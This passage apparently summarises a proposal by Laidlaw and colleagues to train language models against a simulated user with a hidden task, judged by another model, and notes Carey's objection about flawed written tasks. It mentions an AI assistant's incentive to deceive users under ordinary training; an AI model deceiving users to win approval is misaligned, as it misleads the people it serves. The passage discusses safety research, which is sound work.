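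Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. One model would play a user whose task is hidden from the assistant, the assistant would talk to it over several turns, and another model would judge at the end whether the task was done. This would encourage the assistant to ask clarifying questions. It would also reduce the incentive to deceive the user, because the judge would be given the task. The assistant would still learn what users want from the written tasks and the simulated user, so Carey's objection would apply to any mistakes in them.
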